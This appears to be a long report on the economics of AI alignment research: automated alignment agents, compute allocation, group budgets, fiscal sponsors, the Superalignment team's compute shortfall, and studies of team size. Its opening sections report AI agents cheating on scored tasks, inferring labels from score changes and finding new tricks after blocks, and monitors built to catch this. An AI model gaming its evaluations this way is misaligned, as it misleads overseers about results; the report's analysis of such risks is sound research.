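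Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, after 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour, which Anthropic says covers both model access and training.

It is unclear how much the agents save. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid human experts, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, about the same as the agents. The agents made much more progress for that money, but they could submit unlimited answers for scoring, and the humans were adjusting old methods rather than inventing new ones.

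Some of the agents' ideas depended on quirks of the data. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on code. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single answer and infer the correct label from whether the score went up. When the researchers tried to block such tricks, the agents found others.

The later study by Chen and colleagues had stricter controls. Before each training run, one monitoring program checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts and another compared the code with a written description of the method. The agents never saw the test questions. Across the ten problems, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and the researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts.

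They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing it fail. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores per problem, which biases it upward.

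Agents let a small group work with fewer people but raise its compute bill. A founder and a collaborator could plausibly run experiments that once required a team of five or six. The $500,000 that pays for one researcher in the lie-detector example would buy about 27 searches like the $18,000 one. But each search needs its own problem with a meaningful score, and Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck. Agents help less with agendas whose progress nobody knows how to score, including much of alignment theory.

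### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

The strongest objections to automated alignment are in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Resolution's Geoffrey Irving, 2026). The paper argues that even if the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, the research could still convince people that a dangerous model is safe.

Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and that humans judge badly, such as deciding how far the results of an honesty test on a small model apply to a much stronger one. Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but an agent's mistakes could be harder to find for several reasons. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as giving a test for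 scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They can produce more work than anyone has time to read, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for humans to follow.

Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots, so ten of their studies may provide much less evidence than they seem to. Suppose a model being tested is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten studies gives a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If the studies all depend on one assumption and are all right or all wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one study, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls only to 33%.

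Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. The Anthropic experiments avoid the worst of it by choosing problems with a benchmark, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and another version of their paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Still, the unforeseen cheating in the earlier project happened on a problem with an unusually clear score, which makes the worry about vaguer problems more credible.

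The danger is greatest when a developer relies on a large body of automated research to decide whether to release a model, since an error might be discovered only after it has caused harm. The danger is smaller for a small group that publishes one method, because others can test the method and reject it. The group should still budget for checking, preferably by someone who did not run the agents. Bowkis and colleagues also include choosing research directions among the tasks that humans judge badly, so funders have reason to be cautious about letting agents decide which agendas to fund.

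### How a developer might divide its compute

How much compute frontier safety research gets depends mostly on the AI companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single company during the 18 months in which its AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top human experts. In the model, the company starts by putting 50% of its compute into research on stronger models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

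The speed of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for it. Halving the research share slows progress by 29% at first, but delays the end of the period by only about four months because the company's total compute keeps doubling every six months. Safety knowledge, *S*, grows each month in proportion to ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05), where *s* is the safety share of compute. At a 5% share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The monthly risk of losing control of the AI is multiplied by *e*^(−*S*), so each additional 0.69 units of knowledge halves the risk.

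More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and the world spends longer at each level of danger. Gan looks for the division of compute that reduces risk most when customers may lose services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the 18 months.

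| Policy | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The 75% figure is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves. The last row also assumes that customers could not use the compute that capability research frees up at the end of the period. If they could use all of it, finishing on time would be worth more to them, and the best constant policy would take the extra safety compute from customers.

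The answer also depends on how the company already divides its compute. When capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, slowing that research becomes the cheaper way to free up compute in either case. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although this includes free users, internal use and some safety work. Gan also cites an Anthropic figure that safety used about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026, far below the 20% of its secured compute that OpenAI promised to alignment in 2023.

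The model doesn't include researchers outside the company, but its equations can be used to estimate the effect of lending them compute. Moving 0.1% of the company's total compute out of its own safety research would slow its safety learning by about 0.5%. Lending that compute to outside groups would reduce risk if their work added more to the company's safety knowledge than the slowdown took away. This result depends on the assumed returns and on the company adopting what outsiders find.

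Safety knowledge is more useful the earlier it is gained, because it protects against all the danger that comes afterward. This is why the third row does better than the second even though customers lose the same amount. Likewise, lending outside researchers a share of compute now is worth more than lending them the same share a year later. If half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, a group with few processors can still contribute, provided it can see enough of how the company's models behave.

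### Nvidia's offer to British researchers

Outside researchers can also get compute from Nvidia, which makes the chips. In October 2026, it pledged British researchers compute worth $50 million a year. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026), British cloud companies will deliver the compute, and the recipients include Imperial College London, an Oxford-led laboratory called BOLD, and the SOFAIR project, led by University College London.

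At $5 per GPU-hour, $50 million would buy 10 million GPU-hours a year, enough to run about 1,140 GPUs continuously. It would pay for 12,500 searches of 800 GPU-hours each, far more than people in the British field could design and check. If Nvidia values its computing at a higher price, the researchers will get fewer hours, but still a large number.

NVIDIA is offering computing capacity rather than grant payments (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026), so recipients must fund salaries from other sources. The offer also does not give access to closed models. A British group could use the compute to train and examine large open-weight models, but would still need Anthropic's permission to work on an unfinished Claude.

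## Institutional support and its fixed costs

A British group that received some of Nvidia's compute would still need someone to employ its researchers, pay their taxes and manage the money for their salaries. Most costs of this kind are small compared with salaries, but a group has to pay several of them before it can start work, and some are nearly as high for three people as for fifteen.

| Need | How the cost behaves |
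|---|---|
| Legal home | Mostly fixed: a charity must register, file accounts and insure itself at any size |
| Payroll | A small set-up cost, then grows with headcount and with each new country |
| Management | Rises in steps, as the founder runs out of time and the group hires operations staff |
| Office space | Grows with headcount if the group can rent single desks |
| Recruitment | Grows with the number of hires |
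| Security | Mostly fixed |
| Model access | Negotiating with a developer is a fixed cost; usage grows with the experiments |
| Long-term funding | The reserve a group needs grows with headcount |

Management is easy to overlook because small groups rarely budget for it. The founder writes grant applications, deals with the accountant and interviews candidates during hours budgeted for research. Larger groups, such as ARC, hire operations staff for this work.

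The cost of security depends on which models a group wants to study and how. A group that only queries released models needs little beyond good passwords and up-to-date laptops. A group that wants to read a closed model's internal activity has to convince the developer that nobody will steal the model. It may need a separate computing environment, locked-down machines, a log of who opened what, and someone to maintain all this. Most of that work is the same for three people as for fifteen. The developer can insist that the group use the developer's machines, which saves the group money but lets the developer decide what the group may run.

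### Annual budgets for three people and for fifteen

Most of the prices below come from *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, a 2026 funding application by Lyptus Research, which works on AI hacking ability, AI control and interpretability. Lyptus asked for $100,000 to support three people for two months. The table multiplies the application's running costs by six to give annual figures, and leaves out back pay and a $10,000 buffer. The desk price is the £648 a month that LISA, a shared AI safety office in London, listed for dedicated space in 2025. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

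| Item | Three people | Fifteen people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research time | 250 | 1,250 | Sydney rate of $100,000 a person. Assumed: same pay at both sizes |
| Running the group | 50 | 250 | Assumed: half the founder's time, or half a director's time plus two operations staff |
| Models and cloud | 48 | 208 | Sydney rate of $16,000 per researcher. Assumed: steady use all year |
| Research travel | 30 | 130 | Sydney rate of $10,000 per researcher. Assumed: steady all year |
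| Software | 12 | 60 | Sydney rate of $4,000 a person. Assumed: steady all year |
| Desks | 30 | 152 | London price. Assumed: one dedicated desk each, $1.30 to the pound |
| Recruiting | 5 | 20 | Assumed: $5,000 a hire, with one hire or four |
| Security | 33 | 45 | Assumed: $30,000 plus $1,000 a person |
| Sponsor's fee | 24 | 111 | Sydney rate of 5% of the total. Assumed: same rate at both sizes |
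| **Total** | **482** | **2,226** | |
| **Overhead** | **154 (32%)** | **638 (29%)** | Everything except research time, models and cloud, and travel |

A full year of one person's research costs about $193,000 in the small group and $178,000 in the large one. The difference is small because most overhead grows with headcount, and because non-research work takes up a sixth of staff time in both groups. That sixth is half of one founder's time in the group of three, and two operations staff plus half of the director's time in the group of fifteen.

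Security accounts for the whole difference in overhead. Without it, overhead would take 27% of both budgets. If the fixed part of security cost $150,000 instead of $30,000, overhead would take 46% of the small budget and about a third of the large one. A three-person group can therefore spend almost as small a share of its budget on overhead as a larger group does, until it needs access that requires serious security.

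Actual budgets can be much higher than the table's. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should handle superintelligent AI, planned to spend either $4.1 million on 12.93 FTEs or $5.1 million on 16.02 in 2026 (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). Both plans come to about $318,000 per FTE, so fifteen FTEs would cost about $4.8 million. Higher pay may explain much of the difference. Doubling everyone's pay in the table would bring the fifteen-person total to $3.8 million and lower overhead to 25%.

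Published overhead rates are hard to compare. In 2025, Apart Research, which runs weekend research events and fellowships, requested $954,800 to fund eight full-time-equivalent staff for a year. It put indirect costs at 11%, including its sponsor's fee, but its staff budget covered project managers and core operations staff, some of whom would count as overhead in the table above. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent $8.2 million in 2024. About half went to salaries, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its tax return. The other half is a poor measure of overhead because it can include computing and contractors as well as rent.

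### Borrowing an institution

A small group can avoid setting up a charity by working under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that holds the group's money and employs its staff. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* describes the fullest version of this arrangement, in which the sponsor accepts grants for the group, runs its payroll, files its taxes and sponsors any work visas. The sponsor also has the final say over the group's assets.

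Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size and complexity. Apart Research budgeted $47,600 for Ashgro's services, or 5%. Convergence, another fiscal sponsor, charges about 7% of spending, according to *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Convergence looks for projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year, which excludes many first grants.

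A sponsor saves money for the three-person group in the table. Without one, the group might spend $50,000 on a half-time administrator and another $25,000 on accountants, lawyers and insurance. Both figures are guesses, but together they are about three times the sponsor's $24,000 fee. The fifteen-person group pays its sponsor $111,000, which would cover another operations person, so a group with a budget of around $2 million a year has good reason to estimate what running its own charity would cost.

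Sharing lowers the cost of reaching minimum viable scale, but not the number of researchers required. If sharing halved the $400,000 fixed cost in the lie-detector example, three researchers would cost $1.7 million over two years instead of $1.9 million. Two researchers would still have only a 10% chance of a result.

The group also gives up some independence. Superbloom (2026), a design nonprofit that sponsors other projects, takes complete control of, and full legal liability for, any project under its comprehensive arrangement. It also owns any intellectual property the project creates unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. Northeastern University School of Law (2025) warns that sponsors differ in how closely they oversee a project and restrict its spending. Before signing, an alignment group should settle who owns its code, who can block a publication, and whether it can take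 its remaining money to another sponsor.

A shared office lets a group rent desks without signing a long lease. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) listed a hot desk at £450 a month and weekday lunches and dinners at £340 a month, and offered to consider lower rates for researchers who could not pay. Three dedicated desks there would cost about £23,300 a year. Tenants also work near other researchers, who may spot their mistakes. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, lists Apollo Research, Leap Labs and several training programmes among the early occupants.

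These prices probably understate what the space costs to run. Open Philanthropy granted LISA £1,268,000 in March 2025 (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025), enough to rent about 160 dedicated desks for a year at the listed price. A group whose funder also supports its office could lose its salaries and desks together if that funder changed its mind.

Universities offer a legal home, payroll services, libraries and students, and sometimes fund salaries. One member of Aether, a small independent group, planned to continue its research as part of a PhD at the University of Toronto. In return, universities usually take a share of each grant. American universities have often negotiated overhead rates above 50% of direct costs with the US government, although many foundations pay far less. Universities also control hiring. The Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity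 at Oxford, closed in April 2024. By its own account, the philosophy faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later decided not to renew its staff's contracts.

Shared research software saves groups from repeating the same work. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of trained tools for examining the internals of its open-weight Gemma models. Interpretability groups can use these instead of spending GPU-hours training their own. But the tools fit only the models they were trained on, so a group that relies on them may end up studying an old model because the software for it exists. Shared methods also save work. METR had published a method for measuring AI ability, and Lyptus Research applied it to hacking in its first major study. Lyptus's total funding up to then was $73,000.

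### Why the length of a grant matters

That $73,000 came as two grants, $32,000 in September 2025 and $41,000 in November. They paid for a study, published in April 2026, that drew on ten professional security practitioners to judge how hard each hacking task was. The money ran out before the work was finished. The founder, Sean Peters, was short of money from February to mid-April and used personal savings to keep the project going. Lyptus also shelved the other project in the November grant, on how an AI chooses when to attack. It does not give a reason, so the shortage of money may be only part of the explanation.

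Lyptus then needed two more months of funding to register as a charity and write larger applications. Joel Becker, a METR researcher who recommends grants through Manifund, thought the study was competently done but guessed that all its tasks would already be too easy for the newest models. A group in this position loses two months of work, and part of what it has just built goes out of date as AI models improve.

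Becker recommended the full amount, and later another $50,000. He also thought Peters kept asking for too little, which wasted time on both sides. Peters had kept the request small because the group had not yet worked out what to do next and did not want to rush a proposal. This was a reasonable way to treat a donor's money, but it meant the group had to plan its future while raising money for next month's salaries. After Becker's comments, Peters drew up six-month budgets of $300,000 and $600,000. With the smaller budget, the group would probably choose cheaper studies. The larger one could pay for a senior researcher and two or three tests against real organisations.

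Short grants also make hiring harder. *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles*, a job advertisement for Timaeus, offered posts tied to grants of six months to a year, with no guarantee of work after that. An experienced researcher with a permanent job has little reason to accept such terms. Four months after its launch, Timaeus had money only until October and was paying well below the usual rates, and it expected to lose excellent researchers eventually as a result.

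Timaeus got through this period because more money arrived in time. *When you donate can matter more than where* lists a $455,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2023, and grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Apart Research warned in 2025 that its work would stop in June without new funding, but a later appeal, *How Apart Research would use marginal funding*, describes its programmes as running at full capacity.

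Suppose a group spends the first four months of each grant hiring and the last four looking for its next grant. A one-year grant then leaves four months for undisturbed work, while a three-year grant of the same annual size leaves 28. The longer grant costs three times as much and provides seven times as much undisturbed time. However, it commits the funder to three years of support for a group it may come to doubt after the first year.

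Reserves can cover some of the gaps. At the end of 2024, METR had net assets of $5.4 million, about eight months of spending. The three-person group in the table would need some $320,000 for the same protection, and few donors give a new group that much to hold in reserve. Many groups have enough money for far fewer months. *Aether July 2025 Update* (2025) describes about $200,000 to cover salaries and expenses until 1 December, including some for months that had already passed. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gives long-term jobs and the ability to survive changes in funding as benefits of having several funders.

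### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A promise of several years' support protects a group only if someone inside the host can enforce it. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, run it on vast compute, and solve the core technical problems within four years.

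In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured so far on the problem of aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. OpenAI called its new team its chief bet on the problem but expected other teams to contribute too. The pledge did not specify when the compute would arrive. One person familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

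The pledge would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total compute, because it was based only on what the company had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every six months, as in the model of a developer discussed earlier, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the total four years later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported the accounts of about six people who knew the team's work. They agreed that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. Its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, so the team could plan only about three months ahead despite the four-year pledge. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between those reviews.

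All these sources were anonymous, and many feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' account of a shortage. They disagreed about when it began. One said it had existed from the start, while five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped directing the team, which lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute.

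Even so, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, though one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's approach and said it would put more weight on testing models under development.

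This team had a larger staff, more famous leaders and a richer host than most alignment groups, and it lasted less than a year. A small group that accepts compute or model access from a company should get the amount and delivery dates in writing, and find out who can refuse its requests. It should also ask what happens if its main supporter at the company leaves.

### Agendas that outlast their organisations

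Work on the team's research question continued at Anthropic. Leike joined the company in the same month, and in 2026 Wen and colleagues there had their AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the subject of the team's December 2023 experiments. An agenda can move to a new organisation if its methods are public and someone there wants to use them.

A history of AI safety compiled in 2026 suggests that this has happened before. It records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, covering 18 research directions, and compares many of them with yearly counts of papers. It lists no event after 2017 for reward modelling, in which researchers train a model to predict which answers people prefer. But papers on reward modelling and related ways of training models with human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as AI companies adopted these methods for their products. Theory about idealised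 agents, by contrast, became much less prominent after 2021. MIRI, which had worked on it longest, turned to policy in 2024, but a little work continued elsewhere.

The author warns that the number of events reflects how much the project recorded rather than how much happened, and that recent years have much fuller coverage. The paper counts come from keyword searches that the author widened several times, so part of the growth comes from the wider searches. The explanations for why research directions rose or faded are the author's interpretation.

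Only three of the 14 closures or changes of focus in the database are closures: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund, a donor that collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The first two were research groups, and two are too few to show how often an agenda outlives its organisation. Reward modelling is also an unusually favourable case, because companies could make money from it. Not all of the 1,777 papers on training models with human feedback are about alignment, since many people use the technique simply to make a chatbot more helpful.

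A funder can cheaply improve the odds that work continues after a grant ends. It can pay for a few final weeks of documentation, ask for code and data that another group can use, and check that a sponsor or employer will let the researchers take their work with them.

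## What studies of other sciences show about group size and grant size

Too few alignment groups have opened and closed for anyone to estimate how size affects results, but other sciences have much more data. British funders have graded the research of whole universities, and databases link tens of millions of papers to the number of people who wrote them. Researchers have used both sources to study how large a group or team should be, and a few have studied how large grants should be.

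### How working together could raise quality

Research managers often say that a group needs a "critical mass" to survive, usually without giving a number. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to supply one with a model inspired by statistical physics. Let *a* be what an average member achieves alone, and *b* what each working relationship between two members adds. A group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so its total strength is

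*S* = *aN* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2.

Its quality, meaning its strength per head, is

*s* = *S*/*N* = *a* + *b*(*N* − 1)/2.

Quality therefore rises linearly with group size. Each new member raises it by *b*/2, because everyone already in the group gains one more colleague to work with.

Nobody can work closely with 200 people, so the model assumes that a group above some size *U* splits into subgroups of roughly constant size. Each person then has about the same number of close colleagues however large the group grows. As a result, quality rises steeply with group size up to *U* and then nearly levels off. Contact between subgroups still helps a little, but its effect on the slope shrinks with the square of *U*.

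Kenna and Berche call *U* the upper critical mass. They find a lower one by asking where one more researcher would do the most good. On the rising part of the line, quality is *s* = *k* + *mN*, so total strength is *kN* + *mN*² and one more person adds about *k* + 2*mN*. In a group larger than *U*, quality has levelled off, and one more person adds only *k* + *mU*. The smaller group gains more if *N* is greater than *U*/2, so the lower critical mass is half the upper one.

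Kenna and Berche found in *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) that the quality of British statistics groups is about 15 + 1.9*N* for groups of up to 18 people and flat at about 49 above that. Adding one person therefore raises total strength (quality times size) by 36 points in a group of five, 62.5 in a group of twelve and 49 in a group of 25. A funder with one new post would gain the most strength by giving it to the group of twelve, and the least by giving it to the group of five, because that group is below the lower critical mass of nine.

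Despite its name, the lower critical mass is not a minimum viable scale. In this fit, the group of five still has half the quality per head of the largest groups, and the trend does not change when it reaches nine. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, say there is no threshold below which good research is impossible. The upper critical mass is closer to a most efficient scale, because output per person stops rising quickly at that size.

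### What the British grades show

The data come from the Research Assessment Exercise of 2008, which decided how much research money each British university would get. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines*, describe how it worked. Universities entered their staff in 67 subjects, and each full-time researcher could submit four pieces of work from 2001 to mid-2007. Expert panels then judged what percentage of each group's research was world-leading, internationally excellent, internationally recognised, nationally recognised or below that.

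The quality score follows the English funding formula, which gives full weight to world-leading work, three sevenths to internationally excellent work, one seventh to internationally recognised work and none to the rest. A group with 20% of its work in the top category and 35% in each of the next two scores 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 out of 100, about the average for large physics groups.

Kenna and Berche fitted their bent line to each subject separately. The table gives the sizes for the mathematical subjects, computing and a few others. The last column shows how much of the variation in quality the fitted line explains.

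| Subject | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or less | 4 or less | 29% |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 12.5 ± 1.8 | 74% |
| Statistics and operational research | 9 ± 3 | 17.4 ± 5.6 | 60% |
| Physics | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25.3 ± 4.7 | 53% |
| Computing, smallest estimate | 5.6 ± 2.4 | 11.3 ± 4.7 | 41% |
| Computing, middle estimate | 16.3 ± 4.3 | 32.5 ± 8.5 | 43% |
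| Computing, largest estimate | 24.6 ± 5.0 | 49.1 ± 10.0 | 45% |
| English language and literature | 15.9 ± 1.4 | 31.8 ± 2.8 | 74% |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 40.8 ± 8.0 | 28% |

The finding for pure mathematics fits experience in alignment theory, where one or two people have produced work that others use. But Kenna and Berche inferred the figure for pure mathematics. They found no bend in the line relating research quality to group size, and the smallest group had four people, so they concluded that every group was already past the bend.

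In computing, the field closest to most alignment research, three quite different values for the lower critical mass fit the data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche suggest this is because computing combines several kinds of work, from formal theory to experiments, each with its own critical mass. That is plausible, but a range of 6 to 25 people is too wide to help anyone plan a group.

The result for English is a bigger problem for the model. Literary scholars mostly write alone, yet their estimated critical mass is higher than that of physicists, who often need a team to run an experiment. If the bend measured how many colleagues a person can usefully work with, physics should have the higher critical mass. The line also fits English about as well as it fits any subject in the table. Other features of large departments, such as prestige or money, may produce much of the pattern.

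The figures for statistics also depend on whether one data point is included. Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities submitted 30 people jointly and scored only 31. Including that group moves the bend to about 24 people, and quality falls above that size. Kenna and Berche left it out, arguing that two universities are not one group. This is reasonable, but even without it they could not rule out a single straight line with no bend.

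The model also fits only slightly better than a smooth curve. In applied mathematics, the bent line explains 74.2% of the variation, while a logarithmic curve, which flattens gradually and has no critical mass, explains 72.8%. Kenna and Berche prefer their line because its parts can be interpreted. The data support the claim that quality rises with group size and then flattens, but they give little reason to trust any exact critical mass.

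A "group" here means everyone a university entered in one subject, so twenty-five physicists in one group may work on ten unrelated problems. The nearest equivalent in alignment is an organisation with several agendas, or a shared office like LISA, rather than a single agenda.

### Whether size makes groups better

Larger groups may score well for reasons other than collaboration. A good group can attract money and staff, so higher quality may make groups larger. Kenna and Berche reply that if this were the main cause, good groups would keep growing and improving until they approached the maximum score of 100, but the best groups reached only about half of that. They add that it would not explain why the line bends. They accept that good groups do grow, but treat this as a secondary effect.

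This reply assumes that nothing else limits growth. Universities also size departments by how many students they have to teach, and even the best department cannot hire without limit. Berche and colleagues themselves say that strong researchers do better to join large groups because they find more colleagues there. If strong researchers do join large groups, average ability rises with group size, and a model that uses the same average for groups of every size will overstate the effect of collaboration.

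The assessors may also have favoured large groups. In mathematics and computing, 20% of the grade was for research environment, which included income, facilities and research students, and another 10% was for esteem, such as prizes and editorial posts. A large group can collect more of these even if its papers are no better. Together, environment and esteem could change a score by at most 30 points, and the fitted line for applied mathematics rises by about 28 points between a group of one and a group of twelve. This bias could easily explain part of that rise, but it could explain all of it only if small groups got almost nothing for environment and esteem while large ones got nearly full marks.

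Kenna and Berche assume that the grades are reasonably reliable. They found that a later version of the funding formula gave nearly the same critical masses, and that French grades show a similar relation between size and quality. The French data cover only 41 institutions, and the groupings are too broad to show a bend in that relation. The French grades also come from expert panels, which may share the same bias.

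Citation studies can test for a critical mass without relying on panels, and Berche and colleagues acknowledge that several have found none. They respond that those studies looked for a sudden jump in quality, whereas their own model predicts only a change of slope, which is hard to see. They also argue that citations are a poor measure of quality. Among physics groups, the correlation between citations and panel scores per head was only 0.48. The correlation could be weak because citations miss real quality or because panels reward something besides the research, and the grades alone don't show which.

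Studies of smaller units also disagree. The review *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that studies usually find a threshold of about five to eight members, but no conclusive evidence that groups become more productive per person as they grow beyond that size. It also cites two studies, one of Norwegian microbiologists and one of British research units, that found no relation between size and performance.

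Averages also hide large differences between groups of the same size. In 2008, Lancaster's physics group ranked first with 26 people, above Cambridge's, which entered 141. Berche and colleagues notice that groups just above the upper critical mass often do unusually well, and suspect this is because their members still manage to talk to one another. Whatever the cause, a funder can learn more from how a group works than from how many members it has.

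### Small teams and disruptive papers

A funder may care less about average quality than about whether a group can open a new line of research. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) studied this using more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The final version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, appeared in *Nature* in 2019 and covered more than 65 million. Its main finding became one of the best known about scientific teams.

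They used a measure called the disruption index, which looks at what later papers cite. If a later paper cites a study and ignores the study's own references, the study seems to have replaced what came before. If the later paper cites both, the study seems to have developed existing work. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite only the study, *B* the number that cite both the study and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite at least one reference but not the study. The index is

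*D* = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*),

which runs from −1 to 1.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues found that larger teams scored lower on disruption. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. About two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for topic.

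In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which would fail. In his own study, though, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. Perhaps cautious reviewers chose safe projects, or teams felt bound to the plans in their applications. In either case, funding small teams may not be enough to produce disruptive work.

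Later researchers questioned whether the effect exists. Over the decades that the data cover, teams grew and reference lists lengthened. A longer list lowers the index even when the study is equally original. Suppose six later papers cite only the study, two cite both the study and one of its references, and two cite a reference but not the study. The index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Now suppose the study had listed more references, so that one of the six papers also cites a new reference and ten further papers cite the new references but not the study. The index falls to (5 − 3)/20 = 0.1.

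Alexander Petersen and colleagues adjusted for reference list length and citation count, and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result but attributed it to counting only the first five years of citations. They argued that small teams' work takes longer to attract attention, and found that small teams were again more disruptive when they counted ten or more years of citations. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes the dispute as unsettled and uses it to show how much such findings depend on analysts' choices.

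The strongest challenge comes from Huang and Xie (2026), who analysed about 47 million papers in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors, then recalculated the disruption index. Larger teams now scored higher with both two-year and thirty-year citation windows, so the length of the window can't explain the reversal.

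Huang and Xie also propose a new index that compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the results. This index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested both indexes on six lists of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize winners. Given one celebrated paper and one ordinary paper, the new index ranks the celebrated one higher 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index.

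The new index has a problem too, because it may partly measure popularity. Suppose a study cites a reference that has 100 citations, and 5% of the papers citing the study also cite the reference. If the study has 1,000 citations, its score against the reference is (950 − 50)/(950 + 50 + 50), or about 0.86. If it has 20 citations, the score is (19 − 1)/(19 + 1 + 99), or about 0.15. Celebrated papers and papers by larger teams both tend to have many citations, so they could score well without being more original.

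The small-team advantage is therefore too doubtful to justify a policy of funding small teams, but the evidence for large teams is not much better. Huang and Xie say they have not shown that adding people to a team makes its work more disruptive. Alignment researchers have another reason to be cautious. In the original study, the small-team pattern did not hold consistently in computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences that the study's database did not cover. Much alignment research also appears at conferences or online.

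If small teams' best work does take a decade to be recognised, a funder who expects very capable AI sooner than that would have to help other researchers find and use the work. It could, for example, pay for code, explanations and visits to other groups.

### How fields form

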